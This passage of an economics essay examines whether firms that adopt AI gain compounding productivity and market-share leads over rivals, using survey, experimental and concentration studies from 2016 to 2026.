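The smallest firms are ahead of those with 5 to 19 employees, so AI use doesn't simply rise with size. Their use also seems to have risen recently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but not significantly among smaller ones. In May, 37% of the largest firms and fewer than 20% of the smallest used AI. By October the difference was still about 17 percentage points, but the ratio of the two rates had fallen from more than 1.85 to about 1.75. Unlike the May figures, the October figures average six surveys, so a change this small could be noise, and it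 doesn't show the smallest firms falling further behind.

Changes in the survey question make longer comparisons unreliable. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about 12% of the largest firms said they did. It then began asking about AI use in any business function, and by February 2026 the figure was around 30%. Joining the two series would make the gap between large and small firms appear to widen sharply in a single winter. On October 19, 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI. Results collected since then may not be comparable with earlier ones.

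A yes-or-no question also fails to distinguish a firm that drafts an occasional letter with AI from one that has rebuilt its operations around it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, measures depth of use as well as adoption. It reports that 18% of firms used AI over the winter of 2025–26, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57% had it in three or fewer business functions. Adoption rates can therefore converge as they near their ceiling while depth of use keeps diverging, so the Census figures and OpenAI's could both be right.

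*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. About 69% of the firms used AI, with higher rates among the more productive ones. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

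### How far apart firms are in productivity

Economists track whether gaps in output are growing by looking at productivity dispersion, the spread of productivity among businesses in the same industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau publish figures in their Dispersion Statistics on Productivity, which cover 86 American manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021.

The agencies start with each plant's revenue, adjust it for price changes and divide it by the hours its staff worked. They take the natural logarithm of the result and subtract the industry's average, so a plant isn't marked down for being in a low-productivity industry. Then they rank the industry's plants and calculate the interquartile range, which is the value at the 75th percentile minus the value at the 25th. A plant that makes $260 of goods per hour worked and one that makes $100 are about 0.96 apart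 on this scale, whatever the industry's average is.

In 2021 the interquartile range of log productivity averaged 0.95 across the 86 industries, so a plant at the 75th percentile made about 2.6 times as much per hour as one at the 25th (e^0.95 ≈ 2.6). Differences this large existed long before generative AI. Some of the gap may reflect prices rather than efficiency, because a plant that can charge more than its rivals for similar goods earns more revenue per hour.

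That average counts a workshop and a car factory equally, and it is volatile. It fell from 0.995 in 2018 to 0.853 in 2019, then rose to 0.957 in 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that plants rotate in and out of the sample, which can cause such swings. Weighting plants by hours worked gives a steadier series, which rose from 0.754 in 1987 to 0.937 in 2021, or from about 2.1 to about 2.6 when expressed as a ratio.

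If the gap were compounding, its increases would get larger over time, and they mostly didn't. The gap rose by 0.067 between 1987 and 1997, by 0.058 over the next decade and by 0.033 over the one after that. It then rose by 0.025 in the four years to 2021, a faster annual rate than in the previous decade but no faster than in the first.

The gap in total factor productivity barely widened. Its input-weighted interquartile range rose from 0.457 to 0.489, about a sixth of the increase in the range for output per hour. Much of the wider gap in output per hour therefore probably comes from some plants using more machinery and materials per worker, and only a small part from getting more out of the same inputs. An advantage from AI could appear in either measure, depending on whether the plant gains it by buying equipment or by improving how it operates.

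None of this evidence can yet show the effect of generative AI. The manufacturing series ends in 2021 and a companion series for retail ends in 2017, both before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The agencies published the 2021 manufacturing data in September 2024 and had not extended the series by August 2026. With the same lag, the data for 2026 would arrive around 2029.

Even then, the effect may be hard to see. Suppose the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues are right about the average gain of 1.4%, and the leading half of firms gains 2.8% while the rest gain nothing. The interquartile range would widen by about 0.028 over three years. The weighted series rose by that much in 2020 alone, after falling by 0.047 the year before.

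### Growth in a few industries is a different gap

More recent productivity figures exist only for whole industries. According to Fortune (2026), Morgan Stanley economists found that the quarter of US industries most exposed to AI contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2.4% growth in productivity over the year to the end of 2025, up from 0.7 points a year earlier.

Firms in different industries mostly aren't rivals, so this evidence doesn't prove that AI leaders are pulling away. Suppose every software company becomes 10% more productive and no restaurant improves. Software then accounts for all the growth, yet no software company has gained on another. Now suppose the best restaurants become 10% more productive and the worst become 10% less productive. The best have gained about 20% on the worst, but if the two groups are the same size, restaurants as a whole contribute nothing to growth.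 Industry totals can miss the gap between rivals, so the dispersion statistics subtract each industry's average first.

Large industries also contribute more simply because they are large, and an industry can be exposed to AI without using it. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) also found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* that a small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that had adopted more AI grew faster, but adoption explained little of the change in which industries drove growth, so it is risky to credit AI with most of what Morgan Stanley measured.

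### What a widening gap can turn into

Well before generative AI, economists worried that leading firms were pulling away from the rest. *The Best versus the Rest*, an OECD study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016), compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with all the others across more than twenty countries. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker grew by about 2.8% a year at the leading manufacturers and 0.6% at the rest. In services, the figures were 3.6% and 0.4%. Over twelve years, those rates widen the log gap in output per worker by about 0.26 in manufacturing and 0.38 in services, far more than the change among American plants over the same period.

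Andrews and colleagues picked the top 5% afresh each year, as OpenAI does each month. They found that overall productivity did worse in industries where the gap in total factor productivity grew most. If the leaders' own advances fully explained the widening gap, those industries should have done better. They suspect that ideas began spreading more slowly from leaders to laggards, which would raise ρ even if the leaders did nothing new.

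Later OECD work looked more closely at the least productive firms. Using data from 16 countries, Berlingieri, Blanchenay and Criscuolo (2017) found in *The Great Divergence(s)* that the productivity spread grew mainly because these firms fell further behind the middle. The top pulled away from the middle only in services. In *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants* (2020), Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues found that laggards tend to catch up, but more slowly in industries that depend heavily on digital technology and skilled staff. AI is both digital and skill-intensive, so it is reasonable to worry that laggards will catch up slowly here too. They would still be catching up, though, and findings about older software may not apply to a tool that firms can rent by the month and instruct in plain English.

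A widening gap can also be an early stage of ordinary progress. Foster, Grim, Haltiwanger and Wolf (2018), in *Innovation, Productivity Dispersion, and Productivity Growth*, followed American industries after surges in the number of new firms. Productivity dispersion rose first, and productivity growth rose later. The pattern was stronger in high-tech industries. Their explanation is that a new technology attracts many firms that try different ways of using it. Some succeed and others fail, so differences in productivity grow. The successful firms then expand while the others shrink or close, which raises the industry's productivity. They also found that the pattern changed after 2000, so it may not be a reliable guide to AI.

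The productivity gap between American drinks manufacturing plants widened sharply after 1994 and later narrowed again. In 1994, a plant at the 75th percentile of total factor productivity produced about 1.8 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 25th. The ratio rose to 3.3 by 2000, was still 3.2 in 2007, and was back to 1.8 by 2021. An economist writing in 2000 or 2007 could have made a good case that the leaders were pulling away permanently.

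Both compounding and diffusion therefore predict that the gap will widen early, so distinguishing them requires data from later years. If AI is diffusing, the log gap between the early leaders and the same set of followers should peak and then shrink, and industry productivity growth should speed up as the followers learn what the leaders know. If the lead compounds, that gap should keep growing at an increasing rate even after AI is common and cheap. A gap that stops growing but never closes would suggest a persistent lead, perhaps from better management.

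A shrinking productivity spread could still be misleading if it shrinks because failing firms close. In the experiment-and-shakeout story, the surviving firms may end up similarly productive while a few of them hold most of the sales.

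## Estimating what AI adds to a firm's productivity

OpenAI's heaviest business users now consume far more tokens per person than its typical business users. A lead in AI use can compound only if the extra use makes a firm more productive and leaves it with more money to reinvest. That effect is hard to measure because the firms that adopt AI were already larger, better managed and more digital than other firms.

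### How much of the adopters' advantage comes from AI

For *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (2026), OECD economists Calvino, Costa and Haerle used official business surveys from 15 countries. The survey records are confidential, so the economists wrote one program and researchers in each country ran it on their own data.

In ten countries, firms that used AI had significantly higher turnover per worker than firms of similar size and age in the same industry. The difference ranged from 7.7% in France to 31% in Belgium. When the comparison also accounted for what else each firm had, such as cloud computing, customer-management software, fast broadband and, in the few surveys that covered them, computer specialists and computer training, the difference remained significant in only two of the ten countries and was much smaller in both.

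Most firms that did well with AI had already gone digital. AI may still have helped them, since a real gain of 2% or 3% could easily be too small for these surveys to detect. A firm may also buy cloud storage because its AI project needs it, and a comparison that holds cloud storage constant then removes part of what AI contributed. The first set of figures is probably too high, and the second may be too low. The surveys ran from 2017 to 2023, so they mostly cover AI from before the generative boom.

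Firms that build their own AI may be an exception. *AI, human capital and productivity* (Calvino, 2026) reports that in France, selection doesn't seem to explain the advantage of firms that develop AI, though it probably explains that of firms that only use it. This could be because rivals can buy the same tools, but it could also be because only firms with excellent engineers try to build AI.

Comparing firms' productivity growth instead of their productivity levels removes the effect of fixed differences between them. Calvino and colleagues describe a forthcoming study by Frederic Warzynski that does this for Denmark, where the share of firms using AI rose from 7% in 2017 to 36% in 2021. Over two years, value added per worker grew 3.7% more at early adopters than at other firms. But the early adopters had started hiring more technical staff before they adopted AI, so some of the extra growth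 might have happened anyway.

### Borrowing the adoption rates of American firms

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to correct for selection with an instrument, a variable that affects whether a firm adopts AI but has no other connection to its productivity. Their data come from a European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States, which they linked to the firms' accounts.

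Researchers matched each European firm with American firms of the same size and in the same sector, with similar innovation, investment, management practices and outside finance. They used the share of those American firms that used AI to predict whether the European firm did. They then compared productivity across European firms with high and low predicted adoption, allowing for country, sector, year and the firms' finances. They concluded that AI raises labour productivity by 4%. Adopters didn't employ fewer people, and they paid higher wages.

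Some made-up numbers show how the last step works. Suppose that European firms with high-adopting American peers are 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than those with low-adopting peers, and that they produce 0.8% more per worker. If AI is the only reason for the 0.8%, then:

**effect of AI = productivity difference ÷ adoption difference = 0.8% ÷ 0.20 = 4%**

The method assumes that American adoption of AI reflects what the technology can do for a certain kind of business, not conditions peculiar to Europe. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reproduces the economists' defence that American firms operate under different institutions, rules and policies. This defence works well for factors such as a French subsidy that encourages AI use and also raises productivity in other ways.

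The method deals less well with traits that European and American firms share. A European firm whose American peers are innovative and well managed probably is too, and would be more productive with or without AI. Unless the final comparison fully accounts for those traits, the matching reintroduces the selection effect. The division also magnifies small errors. If better management alone made the first group 0.4% more productive, the true effect of AI would be 2%, half the estimate.

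A worldwide boom in one industry could cause the same problem by raising both AI use in America and sales in Europe. The American sample is also small. Its 800 firms are used to make predictions for some 12,000 European ones, so a few unusual answers could affect many of those predictions.

The survey's measure of adoption also combines "big data analytics and AI". Calvino and colleagues controlled for other technology and found that users of big data analysis still had a significant advantage in several countries, whereas AI users mostly didn't. Some of the 4% may therefore be due to big data. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that loose definitions are one reason estimates differ so much across this literature.

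Even if the 4% estimate is right, the firm has to pay for the capital that produces the gain, which leaves less profit to spend on the next round of AI. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment and software. By a common rule of thumb, a 1% increase in capital per worker raises output per worker by about a third of 1%, so a gain of 4% would take roughly 12% more capital per worker.

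Medium and large firms gained the most. They also adopt more often, with 45% of large firms using the technology against 24% of small ones. This is the study's most interesting result for compounding because it suggests that AI helps most where firms are already strong. But large firms aren't necessarily productive, and a larger increase in productivity could still happen only once.

### What executives and company accounts show

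The 4% productivity gain estimated for many firms conflicts less than it appears to with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten executives reported no effect from AI. The survey covered only the previous three years, so it misses gains from older systems, such as forecasting software installed in 2018. Managers would also find it hard to separate a gain of a few percent over several years from ordinary ups and downs.

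The average productivity gain can be positive even when nearly all firms report no gain. If nine firms in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained 4%, the average gain would be 0.4%.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, mostly in late 2025. When asked directly how much AI had raised labour productivity in 2025, the executives gave an average answer of 1.8%. Calculating the gain from their answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment gave lower figures, about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

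Baslandze and colleagues think the lower figures reflect the time better work takes to bring in revenue. But executives who had just paid for AI may have overestimated its benefits. The executives' forecasts of sales and prices closely match later results, which is some reason to trust them, but nobody can check their estimates of AI's contribution against the accounts.

Baslandze and colleagues found that capital deepening explained only a small part of the gains, unlike in the European study. The rest came from revenue-based total factor productivity, and went mostly to firms that wanted AI for new products or better service, not just for cutting costs. The studies' results may differ because of the technology, since many American firms, especially small ones, paid for subscriptions. Rivals should be able to copy gains from a subscription more easily.

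*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues for the European Central Bank, analyses a December 2025 survey of around 6,000 firms in 12 countries. About 70% of the firms used AI, but only 7% used it significantly. On average, AI users were no more likely than other firms to report rising productivity. Users had a clear advantage only in information technology and research, where light users did about as well as heavy ones.

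That last result is only weak evidence against returns that rise with use, because the measure is crude. A firm counts as improving if its turnover rises while its staff doesn't, or if turnover holds steady while staff falls. A 1% gain counts the same as a 30% gain. The comparison leaves out firms where turnover and staff both rose, because the answers don't show which rose faster. A firm whose AI lead was compounding would probably be hiring, so this measure could miss the firms that matter most here.

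Prices can also distort turnover per employee, as they do revenue per hour at manufacturing plants. Firms that made significant use of AI expected to raise their prices by 0.85 percentage points more than non-users over the next year, perhaps because their products were improving or because they had gained market power.

### Why the costs come first

A firm that adopts AI has to clean up its data, retrain people and change who does what. While staff do this work they produce nothing to sell, so measured productivity falls. Once the new way of working is in place, productivity rises above where it began. Economists call this path a J-curve, an idea Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) developed in *The Productivity J-Curve*.

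Suppose one firm produces $120,000 per worker and another produces $100,000, so the first leads by 20%. The leader moves 5% of its staff onto an AI project, which lowers its output to $114,000 per worker and its lead to 14%. When the project ends, those people return to their old jobs and everyone is 4% more productive than at the start, which raises output to $124,800 per worker and the lead to about 25%. An analyst who compared the firms only before and during the project would conclude that AI reduces leads. Comparing them only during and after it would show the lead nearly doubling, which the analyst might mistake for compounding even though the firm has made a single 4% gain.

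Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, found a J-shaped relationship between AI adoption and profitability among America's largest listed companies. They collected passages on AI from annual reports for 2016 to 2025 and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). Among technology companies, the average net profit margin was 14.4% at a score of 1, 12.4% at a score of 3 and 17.4% at a score of 5. They found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee.

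The margins mostly compare different companies, so they don't show that each company's profits dip and then recover. By 2023 the companies with the top score included Microsoft, Google and Meta, which were very profitable long before generative AI, and some of the highest scorers sell AI as well as using it. Outside the technology sector, too few companies had reached the top score for a useful comparison. Yu and colleagues say that they don't show cause and effect. They also suggest that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive employees may find AI more attractive, which would hide a productivity gain from AI.

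The J-curve is plausible, but it can also excuse any disappointing result, since a researcher can always say the gains will come later. It is a useful explanation only if the researcher says in advance when the gains should arrive. The initial drop in output could also help leading firms keep their lead, because a firm with healthy profits can afford a year or two of lower output, while one with thin margins may have to abandon the project halfway.

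### Why an average gain can't settle the question

Even if we knew for certain that AI makes firms 4% more productive, whether leads compound would still depend on which firms get the gain, how often they get it and whether it grows with the lead. The table starts with the same two firms, 20% apart, and ignores adoption costs.

| What happens | Lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
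|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms gain 4%, once or every year | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Only the leader gains 4%, once | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The leader gains 4% every year and the follower copies each gain two years later | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Only the leader gains 4% every year | 25% | 30% | 78% |
| The leader gains 4% at first, and its yearly gain grows with its lead | 25% | 31% | 259% |

Four of the five rows show the same lead after one year. A study that compares firms only once and finds that adopters are 4% more productive is consistent with all four.

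In the second row the gap widens once and stops. In the third it widens for two years, until the follower is copying the leader's earlier gains as fast as the leader makes new ones. In the fourth it widens as long as the gains continue, but it doesn't compound, because the logarithmic gap grows by 0.039 every year whether the lead is large or small. So ρ is 1, and the yearly gain acts as the outside push b. The lead causes its own growth only in the last row, where ρ is about 1.2.

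To tell these cases apart, a researcher can follow firms for several years and estimate:

**growth = a + c × AI use + d × lead + e × (AI use × lead)**

Here "lead" is a firm's distance above or below its industry average, in logarithms, and "AI use" is 1 for firms that use AI and 0 for the rest. The term c is the average yearly return to AI for a typical firm. The term d is usually negative, because firms that are behind tend to grow faster. The term e shows whether AI speeds up growth more for firms that were already ahead.

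When two rivals both use AI, a and c cancel out and the gap between them has a ρ of 1 + d + e. So the average return, which most of these studies set out to estimate, has no effect on whether the gap compounds. If followers normally close a tenth of the gap each year, d is −0.10, and the gap compounds only if e is above 0.10. With an e of 0.05, AI favours the leader but ρ is 0.95, so the gap still closes, though more slowly than it would without AI. Replacing the lead with years of past AI use in the same equation would test whether experience with AI makes further use more valuable.

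### Do the strong gain more than the weak?

Several experiments with individual workers suggest that e is negative, at least for some jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with access to it resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained most, in both speed and quality, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their quality fell slightly.

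If AI helped weaker workers more across companies, it would help followers catch up. Suppose strong support agents resolve three problems an hour and weak ones two, and AI raises the weak agents to 2.6 but does nothing for the strong. A company with only strong agents averages three an hour before and after. A rival with equal numbers of each goes from 2.5 to 2.8, so the first company's lead shrinks from 20% to about 7%.

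But companies differ in much more than their staff. The support agents all used a tool that someone else had chosen and set up, on a task with fairly clear answers. An owner who asks AI how to run a business may get good or bad advice, and has to decide what to do with it.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested this in Kenya in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to receive either an AI adviser on their phones or an ordinary business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. But in a later draft of the paper, owners who had been doing well before the trial gained about 15%, while those who had been doing badly lost about 8%. An early draft put these figures at about 20% and 10%.

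At the later figures, two owners who started 20% apart would end up 50% apart. This is some of the clearest evidence that AI can widen a gap, because the researchers assigned the adviser at random and sorted owners by their pre-trial results. However, the trial lasted only about five months and tested small businesses that mostly didn't compete with one another. It shows that AI widened the gap once, but evidence of compounding would have to show that this new lead caused the stronger owners to gain more than the weaker ones again in the next period.

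The task probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Calvino cites a review of more than 80 experiments with generative AI, which found that the gains depend on the user, their expertise, their purpose, and whether the task suits what AI can do. The Kenyan adviser ran on GPT-4 and the support assistant on an even older model. Today's agents can finish whole projects, so neither result is a safe guide to who gains most now. Better advice would hurt weak owners less, but agents that can take on whole projects may favor people who know which projects are worth doing.

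Workers' gains can also fail to show up in a firm's accounts. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* describes a June 2026 European Central Bank survey in which about 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more. Those who didn't most often cited the extra time they spent reviewing. If novices produce more drafts and senior staff have to check them, the firm as a whole may gain little.

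Among firms, more of the evidence indicates that stronger ones gain more from AI. Discussing the OECD study at a conference, Schivardi (2026) cited earlier research on southern Europe, where firms with weaker management gained less from computers. Schivardi warned that technology can even lower performance in firms that lack the skills and organisation to go with it, so estimates from adopters may overstate what non-adopters would gain. Aldasoro and colleagues likewise found that firms benefit more from AI when they also spend on training, software and data.

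Castellacci gives the example of KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to 200,000 pages of its own records of past projects. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant but not its records, so the tool's value depended on what the firm had accumulated before AI arrived. The advantage could compound if each new project adds useful material to the archive, but further projects will add little if the archive is already large enough to answer most questions.

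In the euro-area survey, firms that didn't use AI planned to devote 4% of their investment to it over the following year, compared with 11% for moderate users and 20% for significant users. This hints that using AI leads firms to invest in it, which would be the next step in the feedback loop. Ferrando and colleagues call the pattern self-reinforcing, and a compounding lead would look like this at an early stage. But the same pattern would appear if some firms simply have more uses for AI, and so both use it more now and plan to spend more on it. The figures are also for planned investment, and they are shares of each firm's total, not amounts.

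Some of the followers' reluctance comes from not knowing how much their competitors are investing in AI. About 80% of firms in the survey underestimated how many similar firms were investing in AI, by 18 percentage points on average. In a randomised trial within the survey, researchers told some firms how much their domestic competitors had invested, and those firms raised the share of investment they planned for AI by nearly 2 percentage points. An increase of that size would take a typical non-user from 4% to about 6%, still less than a third of the share that significant users planned.

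## Testing whether AI helps the largest firms take more of the market

A firm can become more productive with AI without winning customers from its rivals. Its lead grows through the market only if it turns the gain into lower prices or better products and buyers switch to it.

A superstar firm is a highly productive firm that takes a growing share of its industry's sales. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, using American census records from 1982 onwards. They argue that globalisation and new technology make it easier for buyers to compare sellers, so sales move to the most productive firms. Those firms spend a smaller share of their income on wages because they spread overheads, such as head-office staff, over more sales and set prices further above their costs. As they grow, the share of the industry's income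 that goes to workers, called the labour share, falls.

Suppose a superstar firm pays out 50% of its income in wages and every other firm pays out 70%. If the superstar grows from 20% of the industry's income to 40%, the labour share falls from 66% to 62%, even though no firm has changed the share it pays in wages. Autor and colleagues found that most of the fall in America's labour share came from sales moving between firms, and that the fall was larger in industries where the biggest firms gained the most market share.

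### Measuring a firm's hold on its market

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined market share of the four largest firms. Competition authorities prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share:

**HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

The index runs from near 0, for a market of tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The example below has nine firms, five of which each keep a 5% market share throughout.

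| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D | Top-four share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 75% | 1,750 |
| A takes 10 points from B | 40% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 75% | 2,150 |
| A and B swap places | 20% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 75% | 1,750 |

The top-four share does not capture the second row at all, and neither measure captures the third. A market can stay equally concentrated for decades while a new firm takes the lead every few years, which is the opposite of a compounding lead. So a researcher also has to record how often the leader changes.

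Markups, the ratio of a firm's price to the cost of making one more unit, show whether a leader can charge more as it grows. Few firms publish that cost, so economists estimate it from company accounts, and AI can distort the estimate. Suppose a firm with sales of $100 million spends $80 million on production and $10 million on overheads. If it replaces some production staff with software, its production costs might fall to $70 million and its overheads rise to $20 million. A markup estimated as sales divided by production costs would then rise from 1.25 to 1.43, although the firm's profit would still be $10 million.

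### Three explanations for the same rise

Concentration can rise because the best firms serve customers better, as in the superstar account, or because large firms keep competitors out. De Ridder (2024) offers a third explanation in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*. Software costs a lot to develop but very little for each additional use, so firms that are good at using it can undercut the rest. Customers benefit at first, but potential rivals then have little reason to enter a market where they would have to undercut a firm with such low costs.

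The explanations differ in what should happen next. If leaders grow because they are better, a firm with a better product should still be able to displace them. If they grow by shutting rivals out, markups should rise, few new firms should enter, and the leaders should stay the same. Under De Ridder's explanation, a market can follow the first pattern for several years and then the second.

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the largest 1% of American corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. Any rise in concentration since ChatGPT's release in 2022 could therefore be a continuation of this trend. A useful test has to measure whether concentration rose faster in industries that adopted more AI.

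### When firms had to build their own AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) tests this on American listed companies from 2010 to 2018. It infers each company's investment in AI from its employees' résumés. Sales grew by about 20% more at firms whose AI investment rose by one standard deviation more than average. The growth was mostly at firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

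The extra growth came mainly from new products, and employment grew almost as fast as sales. Revenue per worker, the measure used in many of the adoption studies, would therefore have barely changed even as these firms gained market share.

Cloud computing and AI, though related, had opposite effects on industries in China. Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, study the sharp fall in the price of rented computing in 2013, when Amazon, Microsoft and IBM announced services in China and local providers started a price war. They measured the exposure of 89 industries to each technology by searching companies' registered business descriptions from 2012 for terms such as "web" and "software" for cloud computing, and "machine learning" and "automation" for AI. They compared more and less exposed industries from 2007 to 2018.

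After the price drop, industries one standard deviation more exposed to cloud computing had 13% to 25% more new firms, and their firms were 13% to 16% more likely to close. Exposure to AI had no effect on entry and cut the chance of closing by 6% to 7% on average, but small firms became more likely to close while medium and large firms became less likely. Cloud computing lowered industry concentration, while AI raised it.

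Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of cost. A firm that rents servers pays for what it uses, so a small firm no longer needs a server room. To use AI in those years, a firm first needed data and specialist staff, and a large firm could spread that expense over more sales.

The Chinese study counts "automation" as AI, so many of its AI industries are in manufacturing and part of the result may concern robots. China also introduced policies to promote both technologies in 2013, which could have favoured some industries regardless of computing prices. The sales data behind the concentration measures end in 2016, only three years after the price drop.

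Both studies predate generative AI, which firms can rent much as they rent servers. If the link between AI and concentration depends on the kind of cost involved, it should have weakened once firms could subscribe to AI.

### The link fades after 2019

The link between AI hiring and market concentration has weakened, at least among American listed companies. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) repeats Babina's test using the share of each firm's job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and extends it to 2025. The table gives the change associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in an industry's AI hiring.

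| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| HHI, in logarithms | +0.26 | +0.01 |
| Average markup, in logarithms | +0.05 | +0.04 |

The later period covers only 86 industries, but the data rule out a link as strong as the earlier one, because the margin of error on the largest firm's share is about 3 percentage points either way.

Relying on job advertisements is a bigger problem. A firm that buys ChatGPT accounts for all its staff may never advertise for an AI specialist, so this measure is better at detecting firms that build AI than firms that buy access to it. The market shares also cover only listed companies, so they would not change if a private start-up took the same proportion of customers from each of them.

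Markups kept rising with AI hiring in both periods, which Firooz and colleagues take as a sign that large firms have not lost profitability. They estimate markups from sales and production costs, so some of the rise could come from replacing production staff with software, and some could come from real market power. Firooz and colleagues cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that firms using AI to set prices grew faster and raised their markups, especially the large ones.

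To explain why concentration stopped following AI adoption, Firooz and colleagues built a model in which adopting AI carries a fixed cost. When AI gets cheaper, large firms that already use it cut their costs and gain market share, but more small firms also adopt it and take some of that share back. In the model, the first effect is stronger until about 15% of firms use AI, after which the second is stronger. American adoption is around 18%, so the researchers expect concentration to fall from now on.

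That forecast is fragile because the version of the model fitted to American data has an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at the turning point. Estimates of the real rate also depend on the survey question. In a comparison that Castellacci cites, only 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, which would put the country below the turning point, where AI favours large firms.

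The model has a more serious gap for studying compounding: it compares one steady state with another instead of following firms over time, so no firm reinvests its profits to get further ahead. It can show that cheaper AI may help small firms catch up in size, but it can't show that the feedback from reinvesting profits is too weak to matter.

OECD evidence also suggests that using AI and developing it have different effects. Its *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopt non-generative AI. But firms that patent AI inventions raise their markups faster, particularly in information technology, where AI is a product they sell.

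### Where the AI specialists go

Large firms might still be gathering the people who know how to build AI, even if they no longer gain much from it in the product market. Li, Zheng and colleagues used about 535 million job records to trace moves between employers in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). Among firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia that hired anyone from an AI job, the top tenth made 55.8% of those hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022.

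Other hiring was even more concentrated, with the top tenth of firms making about 83% of hires throughout. Part of the rise in the top tenth's share of AI hiring may also reflect diffusion rather than a small group pulling away, because the top tenth includes more firms when more firms start hiring. Suppose 100 firms hire AI staff, and then another 100 make their first AI hire. The top tenth grows from 10 firms to 20, so its share can jump even if the original 10 have gained nothing.

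Li and colleagues also measured whether past hiring attracts more hiring, which is close to a direct test of compounding. They estimated an exponent α in:

**new AI hires ∝ (past AI hires)^α**

If α is 1, a firm with twice as many past hires as another makes twice as many new hires, so both grow at the same percentage rate. If α is above 1, the larger firm grows faster. For AI jobs, the estimated α was 1.046 in the United States, 1.035 in Europe and 1.239 in Southeast Asia. For other jobs, it was slightly below 1 in all three regions.

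An α of 1.046 is above 1, but not by enough to matter much. If one firm's total of past AI hires grows by 20% a year, the total at a firm with twice as many would grow by about 20.6%. That corresponds to a yearly ρ of 1.008, and the gap between the firms would take around ninety years to double. With Southeast Asia's exponent, it would take about 17 years. Even these exponents may be too high, because a firm that has always been a good place to work attracts people every year without any feedback, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

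The top firms, ranked by how central they were to the flow of staff, also kept changing. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of firms in the top tenth for AI staff were still in it a year later, compared with 90.5% for other staff. In Southeast Asia, the figure for AI staff was only 32%. Some of this turnover is probably noise, since most firms hire few AI specialists and hiring two or three more can change a firm's rank. The data end in 2022, so they don't cover the bidding for AI researchers that followed ChatGPT.

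### Seven technology companies against the other 493

The most widely read comparison in 2026 is much cruder than any of these. In October, the investment firm Apollo published *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, in which its chief economist, Torsten Slok, compares the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Tesla, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple and Meta) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 index. According to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026), Slok finds that inflation-adjusted revenue per employee is rising at the seven and flat at the rest. Fortune (2026) reports his figures for profit margins, which rose from around 15% to 25% at the seven between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026 but stayed near 10% at the others.

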